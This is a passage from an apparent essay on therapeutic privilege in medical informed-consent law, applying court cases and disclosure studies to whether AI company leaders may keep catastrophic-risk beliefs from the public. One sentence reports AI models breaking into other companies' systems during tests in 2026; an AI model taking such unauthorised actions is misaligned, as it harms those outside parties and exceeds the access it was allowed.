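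The second alternative is loosely defined. The Singapore court said it might cover, among others, elderly patients who are "easily frightened out of having even relatively safe treatments". Austin objects that these patients have the legal capacity to decide, and that it is unclear how impaired they must be before a doctor can take part of the decision away from them. Many competent adults are easily frightened, and if the court meant to include them all, it permitted much of what the D.C. Circuit was trying to rule out.

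Canadian judges have considered the privilege more often. Hadskis found ten cases since 1980 that mentioned it in connection with consent to treatment. One judge denied that the privilege existed in Canadian law. Two courts accepted it as an excuse for the doctor's silence. In the other seven cases, it didn't apply because there was no evidence that the patient was vulnerable enough.

The first of the doctor's two successes, *Hajgato v. London Health Association* (1982), concerned an operation to relieve hip pain. The surgeons told the patient that she might get an infection, but not that an infection could destroy the joint, as hers did. The chance of any infection was 1% to 2%, and the chance of one that severe was an unknown fraction of that. The judge noted that she had been nervous and frightened before the operation, and held that this justified describing the risk in general terms.

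In the more troubling case of *Puranen v. Thomson* (1987), a woman about to have a Caesarean section told her anesthetist that general anesthetics did not "take" on her. He asked about her last one, concluded that it had gone normally, and planned an epidural. The epidural had a 10% chance of failing, in which case she would need a general anesthetic, and that carried a one in 1,000 risk that she would feel pain during the operation. He mentioned neither figure because she seemed anxious. The epidural didn't work. She lay awake through the surgery in excruciating pain, unable to tell anyone and thinking she was dying.

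The judge found that the anesthetist had no duty to warn the patient, partly because the risk was "so extremely remote" and partly because she was anxious and he hadn't wanted to frighten her. Before the operation, the risk was even lower, about one in 10,000, because two things had to go wrong.

Hadskis criticizes both decisions for treating two separate questions as one. Whether a risk is material depends on how likely the injury is and how bad it would be. The patient's anxiety matters only afterwards, when the court asks whether the doctor had an excuse for withholding a material risk. A judge who combines the two questions can treat a patient's fear as a reason to call the risk immaterial, and so never ask whether the fear was bad enough to justify silence. Neither judge considered how likely the information was to harm the patient, or how severe that harm would have been. Most people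 are nervous before an operation. These two women may have been far more frightened than most, but the judgments don't show it.

The mistake is worse in *Puranen* than this criticism suggests. The patient had told her doctor that anesthetics didn't work on her. A reasonable person who believed that would attach great significance to even a small chance of being awake during surgery. Her anxiety was therefore evidence that the risk was material to her, but the judge used it as evidence that the risk wasn't material. In *Hajgato* the patient at least knew that infection was possible and could have asked how bad it might get.

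Most of the doctors who failed to justify their silence gave no reason specific to the patient. In *Haughian v. Paine*, a Saskatchewan neurosurgeon didn't mention a one-in-500 chance of paralysis because he routinely left out any risk below 1%. Spence had made the same mistake with a larger risk. In *Stamos v. Davies*, the patient was obviously anxious before a lung biopsy, during which the surgeon injured his spleen. The judge still refused to excuse the silence, writing that "the procedure, after all, was not life-saving; it was elective". A patient who can safely postpone a decision has time to calm down. In 1965 the Saskatchewan Court of Appeal had gone further in a case about medical experiments, allowing "no exceptions to the ordinary requirements of disclosure", since a research subject isn't there for treatment and loses nothing medically by declining.

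### A depressed patient and his wife

In *Pittman Estate v. Bain* (1994), a family doctor stayed silent for a reason that did concern his own patient. The man had received a blood transfusion during heart surgery, and several years later the hospital told the doctor that the blood had carried HIV. The doctor did not tell the patient, in part because the patient had depression. The patient died of HIV-related pneumonia, and his wife, who had caught the virus from him, sued.

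The doctor claimed therapeutic privilege. The Ontario judge accepted that it could apply to news of this kind, but only if the doctor had taken proper steps to establish that the patient's health was so precarious that the news would "undoubtedly trigger an adverse reaction" and cause needless further harm. This doctor hadn't done enough to find out whether his patient could bear bad news. He seems to have inferred that the man couldn't because he knew he was depressed.

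Hadskis thinks "undoubtedly" is too strict, because nobody can be certain how another person will react, and he prefers the significant likelihood required in *McInerney*. He is probably right about the word, but the doctor would have had trouble meeting the lower standard too, since he couldn't tell from depression alone how a patient would react to a particular piece of news. A depressed man may take an HIV diagnosis very badly, but he may also want to see a specialist, put his affairs in order and protect his wife.

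The judge rejected the privilege on the evidence about the patient, without relying on the wife's infection. Her situation still shows a gap in the doctrine. Every version of the test weighs the harm to the patient from hearing the information against the patient's own right to know, and none considers anyone else who needs it. A warning would have given her the chance to avoid infection or, if she already had the virus, to find out and get treatment sooner. No one had judged her too fragile to be told, and she couldn't have asked because she had no reason to suspect there was anything to ask about.

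### Who has to prove it

The D.C. Circuit required the patient to prove that the doctor had kept quiet about a material risk. The doctor then had to produce evidence that the privilege applied. The court reasoned that a person who relies on an exception to a general rule usually has to justify it, and that the doctor normally has the evidence. Spence, for instance, knew why he had not told Canterbury about the risk.

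In California, the doctor must prove that he more likely than not relied on facts that would have convinced a reasonable person of the danger. In Canada, Laskin quoted with approval an American article that called for expert testimony on how disclosure would have affected the patient. In *McInerney*, the Supreme Court of Canada put the burden on a doctor who refuses to hand over records to justify the refusal.

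*Nishi* came just before this change. The majority noted that in nearly every state the patient had to prove everything, and it accepted the two defendants' accounts of their own thinking as expert evidence of what a competent doctor would do. Justice Abe, who dissented, thought the case depended entirely on who had to prove whether the silence was reasonable. He had a point, because with the burden on the patient and the doctors serving as their own experts, it is hard to see how Nishi's family could have won. Hawaii later dropped the rule that medical custom determines what a patient should hear, though according to LSU Law a doctor there can still defend himself with testimony that a reasonable physician would have kept quiet.

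LSU Law's guide also says that courts keep reaffirming the privilege but uniformly reject it when a doctor relies on it. "Uniformly" is too strong even for the United States, because the court in *Nishi* held first that the doctors' silence fell clearly within the privilege. The guide says the case failed because the family had no expert witness, but that was the court's second ground. Still, the guide is right about the general pattern. The privilege has succeeded mainly where judges took the doctor's word for the danger or didn't ask how great it was.

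### When a whole profession keeps quiet

In *Meyer Estate v. Rogers* (1991), Justice Maloney of Ontario denied that Canada had a therapeutic privilege. A patient with long-standing urinary trouble went for an X-ray, and a radiologist injected a contrast medium, a dye that makes the organs show up. Shortly afterwards the patient stopped breathing and died of an allergic reaction. The radiologist had known that the injection killed between one in 40,000 and one in 100,000 patients, and admitted that he had deliberately not mentioned this. He was following the advice of the Canadian Association of Radiologists, which told its members not to mention the risk of death because it reasoned that the information might make patients anxious, and that anxiety would make a reaction more likely.

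Maloney held that the radiologist had failed in his duty to disclose, and that the privilege couldn't excuse him because it wasn't part of Canadian law. Laskin had used "may" three times in the sentence about patients who can't cope, which Maloney took as hesitancy. Maloney also thought that Canada should not adopt the privilege, since it could "swallow" the duty. Hadskis finds the argument from "may" weak, because the word could mean that the privilege applies to some patients and not to others, and because every other Canadian court to mention the privilege has accepted that it exists. Maloney could have reached the same result without rejecting the privilege. The radiologist relied on a policy for all patients, which contained no finding about any one of them, so he would also have failed the test in *Canterbury*.

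The radiologists feared that the warning could do physical harm by making the death it described more likely. A simple calculation shows what they would have needed to know before staying silent.

Suppose that N patients are due for the injection, that all of them accept it if they hear nothing, and that each then has a chance p of dying from it. Silence costs Np lives. Now suppose that the doctors tell everyone. A share r of the patients decline, and anxiety raises the risk for those who go ahead by a proportion a. The number of deaths becomes N(1 − r) × p(1 + a). Telling everyone costs more lives than silence only if (1 − r)(1 + a) is greater than 1, which is the same as

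a > r/(1 − r).

If a million patients have the injection without being told of the risk, 25 will die at the higher of the two risks, one in 40,000. If they are told and 10% decline, 900,000 have the injection, and 22.5 of them would die at the same risk. Anxiety would have to raise the risk by more than 11% for the total to pass 25. The threshold is also 11% at a risk of one in 100,000, where the totals are 10 and 9, because both totals change in proportion to the risk. If only 1% of patients decline, a rise of just over 1% is enough. If half decline, anxiety would have to more than double the risk.

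The radiologists could fairly reply that hardly anyone would refuse a useful test over a risk of one in 40,000. In that case r is close to zero, and telling everyone would be the deadlier policy even if anxiety had only a slight effect. But the fewer patients who would refuse, the harder it is to call the risk material, although a patient may care about a risk that wouldn't change her mind. A doctor needs no privilege to leave out an immaterial risk, so the argument for silence is strongest where the doctor least needs the privilege.

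The sum leaves out several considerations. Some people who decline the test will die of a disease it would have found, which favors silence. But people with a history of allergies have the most reason to decline, or to mention their allergies, when they hear about the danger, so telling everyone might protect those most at risk from the injection. Doctors might also be able to calm anxious patients. And because the sum counts only deaths, it leaves out a patient's interest in deciding what goes into her body and the effect on her trust when she learns that radiologists had collectively agreed not to tell her.

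Courts don't decide these cases by comparing how many people each policy would kill. Maloney didn't, and a judge applying *Canterbury* or *Hii* wouldn't either, because a policy of silence could save lives overall even when there is no reason to think the truth would have harmed the patient in the case.

### A leader speaking to millions

Of the defendants in these cases, the radiologist in *Meyer* is the most like an AI leader who says nothing about catastrophe to avoid frightening the public. Both have adopted a policy for people they haven't assessed. The leader is further from the legal standard, because the radiologist had each patient in the room and could have asked a few questions.

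A leader can know without examining anyone that some people in a large population are as fragile as Anna, but *McInerney* requires a significant likelihood of harm to the particular person who wants the information. If one adult in 100,000 would suffer serious and lasting harm from hearing that AI might kill everyone, that would be 2,500 people in a country with 250 million adults. The chance for any one listener would still be one in 100,000, which nobody would call significant. A doctor who knew who the 2,500 were could take special care with them and speak plainly to everybody else. The leader can't identify them, so he has to keep 99,999 other people uninformed for each one he protects.

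He might then say that individual assessment suits a consulting room, but that someone addressing a whole country should weigh total harm against total benefit, as in the calculation about the injection. That is reasonable, but it is a different doctrine from therapeutic privilege, and he would have to estimate how many people the news would injure and how much good the rest could do with it. If he also accepted the burden of proof from the medical cases, his impression that people couldn't cope with the news would not be enough.

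Most of the fear a leader expects would also fall below the threshold. Being frightened to hear that a technology might cause mass death is about as ordinary as being nervous before surgery. A leader who cited only public alarm would be repeating the reasoning in *Hajgato* and *Puranen*. Unlike those doctors, however, he could argue that the distress would be prolonged. A patient's dread of an operation usually ends when the operation does, but the danger from AI has no end date, so the distress might last long enough to meet even the stricter standard that Hadskis proposes. It would still have to be substantial, and someone who thinks about extinction now and then for years but sleeps and works as usual has hardly been injured.

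*Pittman* raises a further difficulty. When a doctor keeps something from one patient, usually only a few people might have acted on it, and in *Pittman* the one who mattered most was the patient's wife. A leader who keeps something from the public keeps it from legislators, journalists, engineers at other companies and anyone deciding whether to take a job in the industry. Most of them are in no special danger from hearing it, and some could do something about the risk. A leader could brief the government in private, much as the D.C. Circuit suggested that a doctor might tell a close relative when he can't tell the patient. That would be better than telling nobody, but it would still leave out everyone who, like the wife in *Pittman*, could have used the information and had no way of knowing it existed.

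## Reasons for silence that the law rules out

Suppose Anna's surgeon is sure that she will cancel the operation if she hears that two in a hundred patients have a stroke, and equally sure that cancelling would be a mistake. He can't keep quiet for that reason, because courts in several countries hold that refusing treatment isn't the kind of harm that therapeutic privilege requires, however foolish the doctor thinks the refusal. Somerville's *Structuring the Issues in Informed Consent* (1981), a study of Canadian law, proposes that the disclosure "in itself" must do the harm. A heart attack brought on by fright would qualify, but not a stroke that Anna had two years later because she heard the odds and refused the operation.

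Without this limit, informed consent would mean little. Doctors disclose risks so that patients can refuse treatment as well as accept it. If refusal counted as harm, a doctor could withhold any risk likely to make a patient refuse, and would have to disclose only the risks that wouldn't change her mind. The patient would still sign a consent form, but the doctor would have determined her decision by choosing what to tell her.

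A surgeon may stay silent if the news could give Anna a heart attack, but not if it could lead her to refuse surgery and die of an untreated artery, because she can still do something about the artery. If she hears the odds with and without surgery, she can compare them, and the surgeon can argue with her if he thinks she has misjudged them. A heart attack in his office would leave her nothing to decide. In *Hopp v. Lepp* (1980), the Supreme Court of Canada treated a patient's reluctance as a reason for the surgeon to say more, saying that reluctance to have a necessary operation "may demand detailed explanation of why it is necessary".

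### Montgomery v. Lanarkshire

In 1999 Nadine Montgomery was expecting her first baby. She had a degree in molecular biology, and her mother and sister were family doctors. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. Diabetic mothers who give birth vaginally have a 9% to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's head comes out but the shoulders get stuck in the mother's pelvis.

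Staff can free the baby in about 70% of cases by forcing the mother's knees up towards her shoulders. If that fails, they may have to push the head back in for an emergency Caesarean section, or cut through the joint at the front of her pelvis. Most babies escape serious injury. When shoulder dystocia occurred in diabetic mothers, the risk of nerve damage in the baby's arm was about 0.2%, and the risk of cerebral palsy or death from a trapped umbilical cord was below 0.1%.

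The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) recounts that Montgomery's obstetrician, Dina McLellan, told her the baby was larger than usual but didn't mention the risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders get stuck during birth. McLellan accepted that this risk, 9% to 10%, was high. She kept quiet because she thought a grave injury very unlikely and believed that if she warned women, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section", which she considered bad for them. During the birth the baby's shoulders stuck with half his head out, and McLellan pulled him free twelve minutes after his head appeared. He has cerebral palsy affecting all four limbs, and one arm is paralyzed. A planned Caesarean would have delivered him unharmed.

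The Scottish courts asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet, looked mainly at the small chance of grave injury to the baby, and ruled against Montgomery. The UK Supreme Court asked what a reasonable person in her position would want to know, and ruled for her. It pointed out that shoulder dystocia is itself an emergency that no woman would face calmly. A planned Caesarean carried an extremely small risk for her and almost none for the baby.

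The court kept the therapeutic exception for cases where disclosure would seriously harm the patient's health, but warned doctors not to use it to stop a patient from making an informed choice that they think is bad for her. The court said the exception clearly did not apply to McLellan. She should have made sure that Montgomery knew the considerations for and against a vaginal birth, and then explained why she preferred one.

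McLellan's reason for silence also weakened the health board's other defense, that Montgomery would have gone ahead with a vaginal birth even if she had known of the risk. The trial judge had accepted this defense, but McLellan had testified that Montgomery "would have no doubt requested a caesarean section". A doctor who keeps quiet because patients would refuse admits that the information matters to them, and gives strong evidence that silence changed the outcome.

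McLellan also said that she would have explained the risk if Montgomery had asked about it specifically. Montgomery had told her more than once that she was worried about the baby's size, but the trial judge held that this didn't amount to asking about a specific risk. Austin quotes the UK Supreme Court, which called it "a reversal of logic" to require such a question, since the patients who know least need the information most and find it hardest to ask. When a patient does ask directly, Somerville would deny the doctor the privilege altogether, because even a failure to reply may deceive her. The doctor could say that he thinks it better not to discuss the matter and ask whether she agrees, and if she does, she has waived disclosure.

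### A patient whose illness might make him refuse

McLellan's patient was plainly able to decide for herself. LSU Law describes a harder case without naming it, but the facts match the Supreme Court of Texas' *Barclay v. Campbell* (1986). Dr. Lawrence Campbell prescribed antipsychotic drugs to Milton Barclay, who had schizophrenia, without warning him that they could cause tardive dyskinesia, a condition of involuntary muscle movements. Barclay developed the condition, although experts rated his risk beforehand as small to extremely small.

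Campbell's side had a better argument than McLellan's. According to the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (1984), one psychiatrist testified that it would be poor practice to tell a patient like Barclay about the risk "because it would keep him from taking the drugs". Most of the experts thought he would probably have refused the drugs however small the risk, and however dangerous it was to go untreated. The appeals court concluded that he didn't have the reactions of a reasonable person and excused the silence.

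The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision. It said the legislature had not meant to take away a person's right to decide "just because his doctor does not believe his patient is reasonable". A jury should ask whether the risk could influence a reasonable person and, if it could, Barclay was entitled to hear about it too. The court sent the case back for trial without finding Campbell liable. LSU Law's account, in which the court simply rejects his argument, therefore slightly oversimplifies the ruling.

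LSU Law adds that a doctor who believes he must deceive a patient into necessary treatment should seek a guardianship instead. A guardian would hear the risks and could ask about a different drug or a lower dose, whereas nobody on the patient's side hears them if the doctor keeps quiet. But guardianship is slow, and a psychotic patient who refuses his drugs may get much worse in the meantime. It may also take more freedom from the patient than omitting one warning would. The Texas judges acknowledged the psychiatrist's dilemma, but their rule doesn't remove it.

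### How an Ontario court blurred the rule

In *Videto v. Kennedy* (1981), a case about an elective sterilization, the Ontario Court of Appeal summarized *Reibl*. It wrote that a patient's "apprehension and reluctance to undergo the operation" could sometimes justify a surgeon in withholding information or making it more general. Hadskis objects that *Reibl* contains nothing about reluctance. He also finds no sign that the doctor in *Videto* had raised the privilege, and the court decided it didn't apply.

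The Ontario judges may have taken the words from *Hopp v. Lepp*, where the Supreme Court of Canada mentioned both apprehension, which might need "placating", and reluctance, which might need explanation. If so, they used the words to justify withholding information, although the Supreme Court had treated apprehension and reluctance as reasons to say more.

Other courts repeated the mistake. The judges in *Puranen* and *Hajgato*, the two cases in which the privilege succeeded, both relied on *Videto*. The Saskatchewan judges in *Haughian* also relied on it. They rejected the privilege but remarked that nothing suggested a warning would have deterred the patient "from taking treatment essential to his health", which implied that such evidence would have helped the surgeon. A British Columbia judge disagreed in 1993, writing that a surgeon shouldn't leave out the risks to keep the patient from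 being "scared off".

Hadskis compares a frightened patient with a mentally ill one. The Supreme Court of Canada has held that a person who can understand and appreciate the relevant information may make a decision that others find foolish. The decision belongs to the frightened patient unless fear leaves her unable to understand and appreciate that information, in which case the doctor must go to whoever makes decisions for her. Austin notes that in *Hii*, Singapore's Court of Appeal repeated the warning from *Montgomery*. It is hard to see how a doctor could heed that warning and also use the privilege for easily frightened elderly patients, as the same judgment allows.

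### Elective procedures and research

The privilege is also weaker when the patient can safely do without the procedure. In *Kelly v. Hazlett* (1976), which involved a partly cosmetic operation, the Ontario judge saw "no danger in alarming the patient". He thought it "would have been prudent to attempt to alarm" her because the purpose was cosmetic. The judge in *Stamos* took a similar view of an elective biopsy, but Canadian courts haven't been consistent, since the hip operation in *Hajgato* was also elective.

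The law leaves little or no room for the privilege in medical research. In *Halushka v. University of Saskatchewan* (1965), a student accepted $50 to help test a new anesthetic. The researchers told him the test was safe and he had nothing to worry about, though they had never used or tested the drug. His heart stopped, and he suffered permanent brain damage.

The Saskatchewan Court of Appeal held that researchers owe their subjects a duty of disclosure at least as great as a doctor owes a patient. The student in the case was entitled to "full and frank disclosure of all the facts, probabilities and opinions" that a reasonable man would consider. Unlike a patient who goes without treatment, he would have stayed healthy if he had declined to take part.

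Somerville applies the same rule to sick people in research. If a doctor can't safely tell a patient enough to get informed consent to an experiment, the doctor should give an accepted treatment instead. She would consider an exception only if the patient's life or health is in serious danger and the experiment is the only hope. Even then she hesitates, because the exception could too easily turn dying people into research subjects who don't know what they have agreed to.

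### What a leader may be afraid of

An AI leader who keeps quiet because the public might demand regulation or a halt is in much the same position as McLellan. McLellan seems to have sincerely believed that most women were better off without a Caesarean, and she could have been right about most of them, but her sincerity didn't help her. A leader may sincerely believe that a halt would delay medical cures or give less careful countries the lead, but he can argue that in public while also disclosing the risk. If he expects that disclosing his belief about the risk would change how people vote, he already thinks it matters to their decision.

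If the leader fears that people will despair or harm themselves, his excuse is of a kind the law permits. Someone who stops sleeping, becomes depressed or attempts suicide after hearing that AI might kill everyone has been harmed by hearing it, as Anna would be if the news gave her a heart attack. The leader would still need evidence of that harm, and a general worry like the radiologists' in *Meyer* wouldn't be enough.

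Other reactions are harder to classify. A student might leave college because she no longer expects to have a career, or a couple might decide not to have children. People who can understand the evidence are entitled to make these decisions, even if an outsider may think them sad or mistaken. If fear has left the student unable to weigh anything, she has suffered an injury and the decision is a symptom of it. A warning might also cause a run on a sound bank, which would hurt people who may never have heard the warning. That could be a good reason for a leader to choose his words carefully, but it doesn't support therapeutic privilege, which concerns harm to the person who would be told.

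### When the speaker gains from calm

People often keep quiet for a permitted reason and a forbidden one at once. McLellan canceled a late scan partly because she felt the earlier results were making Montgomery anxious, so she was thinking about her patient's state of mind as well as about Caesareans. The UK Supreme Court still found that the therapeutic exception did not apply. Spence had also worried both that patients would refuse treatment and that they would be upset, and the D.C. Circuit dealt with the two reasons separately.

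Somerville says that the privilege shouldn't apply when refusal is "the only reason" for silence, which leaves open what happens when it is one of several. The simplest answer is to disregard the forbidden reason and ask whether the others would be enough by themselves. Suppose Anna's surgeon fears that the news will give her a heart attack, and also that she will cancel and he will lose his fee. If the medical evidence of danger to her heart is good enough, he may still have an excuse despite his interest in the fee. If the evidence is thin, he can't make up for it with his belief that she ought to have the operation.

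The fee makes the doctor a worse judge of the evidence, and he may not notice. Somerville sees a suggestion in the Canadian cases that the privilege may apply only when someone else, presumably another doctor, agrees that it should. That would be a sensible requirement for anyone who profits from keeping the patient calm. In *Cryderman v. Ringrose* (1978), an Alberta case about an experimental method of sterilization, the trial judge similarly called for a critical look at what a doctor discloses when a treatment is "prescribed by its very inventor".

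AI leaders also benefit from a calm public, which is less likely to demand strict rules. A leader who says he is sparing people's feelings may be telling the truth, but his opinion of what the public can bear is weak evidence unless someone with nothing to gain, such as a psychiatrist or a public health researcher outside the company, supports it.

A leader's behavior towards other audiences is also evidence of his motive. Legislators who have to write rules for AI are unlikely to be injured by a frank briefing. Telling them everything while speaking more gently to the public would fit a protective motive. If he keeps his belief from legislators too, he probably has some other reason, although he might say that legislators leak. It would be more suspicious still if he described his product's dangerous power to investors, who might see it as a sign of commercial value, but told voters that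 the subject was too upsetting to discuss.

### Whether the public is a research subject

If AI development counted as research on the public, then under *Halushka* even a well-founded fear of causing despair would not excuse silence. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation* makes the comparison to research, arguing that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without institutions to prevent harm. Its examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, families who receive rent-free housing for taking part in a marketing experiment, and mobile phone companies in Africa that offer their customers to firms testing new financial technology.

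Those projects look much like research, because somebody is trying out a system on identifiable people to learn from the results. Chatbots fit the comparison less well, because most users want help with something, even if the company also learns from how they use the chatbot and builds the next version accordingly. The comparison works better for the companies whose systems AI models broke into during tests in 2026. Those companies got nothing in return for becoming part of someone else's test, and they never agreed to it, whereas the student in *Halushka* had at least volunteered for something.

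The best objection is that trying something new isn't always research in this sense. The doctor in *Cryderman* was sued again in *Zimmer v. Ringrose* (1981), over sterilization with silver nitrate. In a passage reproduced by Alexi, the Alberta Court of Appeal distinguished this from *Halushka*, where nobody intended the participant to benefit medically. The silver nitrate was meant to spare the patient an unwanted pregnancy, so the court considered it an innovation in treatment. It worried that treating every new method as an experiment would discourage medical progress. An AI company could make the same argument about a product that people choose to use, or about research that might lead to cures.

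That is a fair answer to the charge that every chatbot user is a research subject, but it does little to justify silence. The trial judge in *Cryderman* also declined to follow *Halushka* but still required a high degree of disclosure that the treatment was new and risky. And the sterilization patients stood to gain from the procedure that endangered them, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would also kill people who had never used it.

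The comparison is also weak because a whole population can't consent the way a research subject can. *Free and Informed Consent*, part of an older Canadian research policy, generally requires subjects to consent before the research begins and throughout it. If everyone on Earth had to agree to AI development, one refusal would stop it, and the same rule would stop most power stations. Countries usually make such decisions through laws and elections. This objection defeats the demand for everyone's individual consent, but not the case for telling people about the risk, since voters need to know about a danger to decide what to do about it.

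A leader might reply that there is no time to ask because a rival will build the technology first. Medicine makes some allowance for emergencies. *Problem of consent in emergency medicine research* (2001) warns that researchers might never prove some life-saving treatments if they had to abandon every study that lacked consent. But the public can answer, unlike a patient who arrives unconscious. Amodei has also said that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, AI development is somewhat like the biopsy in *Stamos*, which could have waited while the patient heard the risks. One company may be unable to wait while its rivals carry on, but that is a reason to tell the public and governments why the companies need to slow down together.

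## Whether distressing information harms the people who receive it

Most people who hear frightening medical news are upset for some days or weeks and then recover. A few are seriously harmed, mostly soon after hearing it, though it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from the news rather than the disease. The doctors in the cancer surveys of 1961 and 1979 judged the danger from clinical experience and reached opposite conclusions. Researchers have since measured the danger, in several cases by randomly assigning people to receive different information.

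### Warnings before an operation

Spence kept quiet about paralysis partly because he thought the warning would upset patients. In *Who's afraid of informed consent?*, Kerrigan, Thevasagayam and colleagues (1993) tested whether warnings about risk made patients more anxious, studying 96 men waiting for hernia repairs at two hospitals in Sheffield, England. They measured each man's anxiety before and after giving him either a simple or a detailed sheet about possible complications, chosen at random. Among men who read the detailed sheet, the average score rose from 33.7 to 34.8, a change small enough to be due to chance. Among men who read the simple sheet, it fell from 34.6 to 32.3. That drop is less likely to be due to chance, but it probably mattered clinically only for men who had been very anxious to begin with.

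Kerrigan and colleagues concluded that detail does not make patients significantly more anxious. That is fair, but they based it on comparing each group with itself. Men who read the detailed sheet did about 3.4 points worse on anxiety than men who read the simple one. A surgeon who goes into detail may therefore reassure patients a little less, which is a real loss but far short of the serious harm that courts require for therapeutic privilege. The trial also did not test withholding the risks altogether, because even the simple sheet described complications.

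Average anxiety can stay the same while some patients become more anxious and others calmer. *Anaesthetists' and surgeons' attitudes towards informed consent in the UK* cites a study in which up to 40% of patients felt more anxious after hearing the risks of their procedure. The way patients get the information seems to matter too. In *The effects of informed consent format on preoperative anxiety*, 91 people about to have lower wisdom teeth removed got the same kind of information in a conversation, in writing or on video. The video made patients more anxious, while the conversation and the written sheet calmed them somewhat. But the trial excluded people with anxious personalities, the patients a dentist would worry about. Neither trial helps much with Anna's case, because both used questionnaires to measure anxiety and her surgeon is afraid of a heart attack.

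### Learning your risk of Alzheimer's disease

Someone who hears that AI might end in catastrophe is more like a person who learns that she has a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease than like a hernia patient. She may live with that risk for decades, whereas a hernia patient finds out within weeks whether anything went wrong.

The ε4 version of the APOE gene makes Alzheimer's more likely. Experts used to advise against testing healthy people for it, largely because they feared the emotional effect. Green, Roberts and colleagues (2009), in *Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease*, report on the REVEAL trial, which tested whether this fear was justified between 2000 and 2003. The trial recruited 162 healthy adults who had a parent with the disease. A genetic counselor showed everyone the usual risk for people with an affected parent. The researchers randomly assigned 111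 participants, 53 of whom carried ε4, to also learn their own APOE result. The other 51 did not learn theirs.

Over the following year, the two groups averaged almost the same scores, 4.5 and 4.4 on a 63-point anxiety scale and 8.8 and 8.7 on a 60-point depression scale. Good news for non-carriers could have canceled out bad news for carriers, so the carriers' own scores matter more. Carriers also did about as well on both scales as people who had been told nothing, and the data ruled out an average difference of 5 points, the smallest that Green and colleagues considered meaningful to a patient.

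The carriers did feel more distressed about the test itself at first. The table gives average scores on a 75-point scale, where 20 or more may indicate significant distress.

| Time since disclosure | Not told | Told they carry ε4 | Told they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6.7 | 9.4 | 5.2 |
| 6 months | 8.9 | 8.6 | 4.2 |
| 12 months | 7.7 | 8.5 | 5.1 |

At six weeks the carriers scored 2.7 points higher than people who had not been told, and the trial was too small to rule out a true gap of more than 5 points. By six months the gap had gone. Carriers were more likely than the others to say that the result had affected them badly, but no less likely than non-carriers to say they would take the test again. Withholding results also had drawbacks. Of the people who didn't get their results, 16% dropped out, compared with 5% of those who did, and some were plainly annoyed at being refused.

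Like people who fear an AI catastrophe, the carriers faced a danger with no end date. They were about 50 on average, their parents had typically fallen ill in their late sixties, and they could take no medical action based on the result. A year after learning it, their distress was still close to that of people who hadn't learned theirs.

But the carriers had help that a television audience doesn't get. They attended a 90-minute group session and met a counselor individually, and the researchers interviewed anyone whose scores rose too far. They had also chosen to find out. Green and colleagues excluded only two people for high depression scores, but of the 301 who took part in the first telephone interview, 130 chose to drop out before the random assignment. Some were presumably just busy, but others may have left to protect themselves because they were the people the news would have upset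 most.

A trial of this size can't rule out rare harm. Thirteen people had scores or changes bad enough to prompt a safety check: three who had not been told their results (6% of that group), four non-carriers (7%) and six carriers (11%). Green and colleagues described them as evenly spread, though the share was highest among carriers. None of the thirteen blamed the test. They mentioned things like illness in the family and stress at work, but people aren't always right about why they feel bad. Only three of the 111 people who learned their results had inherited ε4 from both parents, which raises the risk further, and two of those three were among the six carriers. This pattern could easily be a coincidence.

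Even if none of the 53 carriers suffered serious harm from the news, the trial would still be compatible with a risk of serious harm as high as about 5.5%, or one carrier in eighteen. If each carrier had that risk, the chance that all 53 would escape serious harm would be (1 − 0.055)⁵³, or about 5%.

A later trial, reported in *CONNECT4 APOE* (Wood, Langbaum and colleagues, 2026), included far more people with two copies of ε4. Genetic counselors gave results by telephone or video to 598 healthy people aged 60 to 75, 130 of whom had two copies. Within a week, those 130 people's average distress about Alzheimer's had risen by 1 to 1.5 points on a 40-point scale. After six months it was within a point of where it started. Everyone in the trial got a result, so there was no comparison group of people who weren't told, and the researchers had excluded anyone with more than mild depression or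 anxiety. The news may also not have surprised people with two copies much. Before hearing it, they put their lifetime risk of the disease at about 50% on average, and six months afterwards they gave almost the same figure.

Other carriers found it harder. *Psychological, behavioral and social effects of disclosing Alzheimer’s disease biomarkers* describes a 2005 study by Romero and colleagues in which 8 of 27 carriers said they felt depressed a month after learning their result, and 4 still did at ten months, while no non-carriers said so at any point. Feeling depressed isn't the same as having a depressive illness, and the researchers wrote their own questions instead of using a standard scale. But a group's average could change little even if 4 of its 27 members felt low for most of a year.

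### Opening a result at home

People usually learn about AI risk from headlines rather than from a trained counselor. The nearest medical equivalent is a patient who reads a test result online before a doctor has explained it, as most American patients have been able to do since 2021.

For *Perspectives of Patients About Immediate Access to Test Results*, Steitz, Turer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 8,139 patients and caregivers at four American medical centers. Among those with normal results, 5.0% said they were more worried after looking, compared with 16.5% of those whose results were not clearly normal. Yet 95.3% of this second group wanted to keep seeing their results immediately. Only 19% of those invited replied, and people who liked the system were probably more likely to reply. The survey also left out anyone who had avoided looking. Most of the tests were blood tests, where an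 abnormal result may mean something as minor as slightly high cholesterol.

A larger survey, *Patient Anxiety About Immediately Released Laboratory Test Results* (Suresh, Steitz and colleagues, October 2026), covered 13,898 patients at one of those centers, Vanderbilt, whose medical records confirmed that they had opened their results. Of these patients, 28% reported having been at least somewhat anxious while waiting, and 4.6% were more anxious after looking than before. An abnormal result made no clear difference to whether anxiety rose, but it rose more often in patients who had been more anxious while waiting and in those whose tests could diagnose cancer. Nearly 80% of the patients who became more anxious still planned to open their next result immediately. All the respondents were recalling how they had felt before looking, and a patient who has just had good news may misremember how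 frightened she was.

Many patients feel better after getting a test result, even one they didn't want, because the wait is over. Hearing that there is a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade instead gives people something new to wait for. The surveys of test results are therefore less reassuring about AI warnings than they seem.

Research on doctors who admit uncertainty is more relevant here. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 members of the British public two videos of the same consultation, about either headaches or a change in bowel habit. In one, the doctor was open about being unsure of the diagnosis. This raised viewers' worry by about 1.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but an estimated 64% of people would prefer that version. The viewers were judging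 someone else's consultation and might feel differently about their own.

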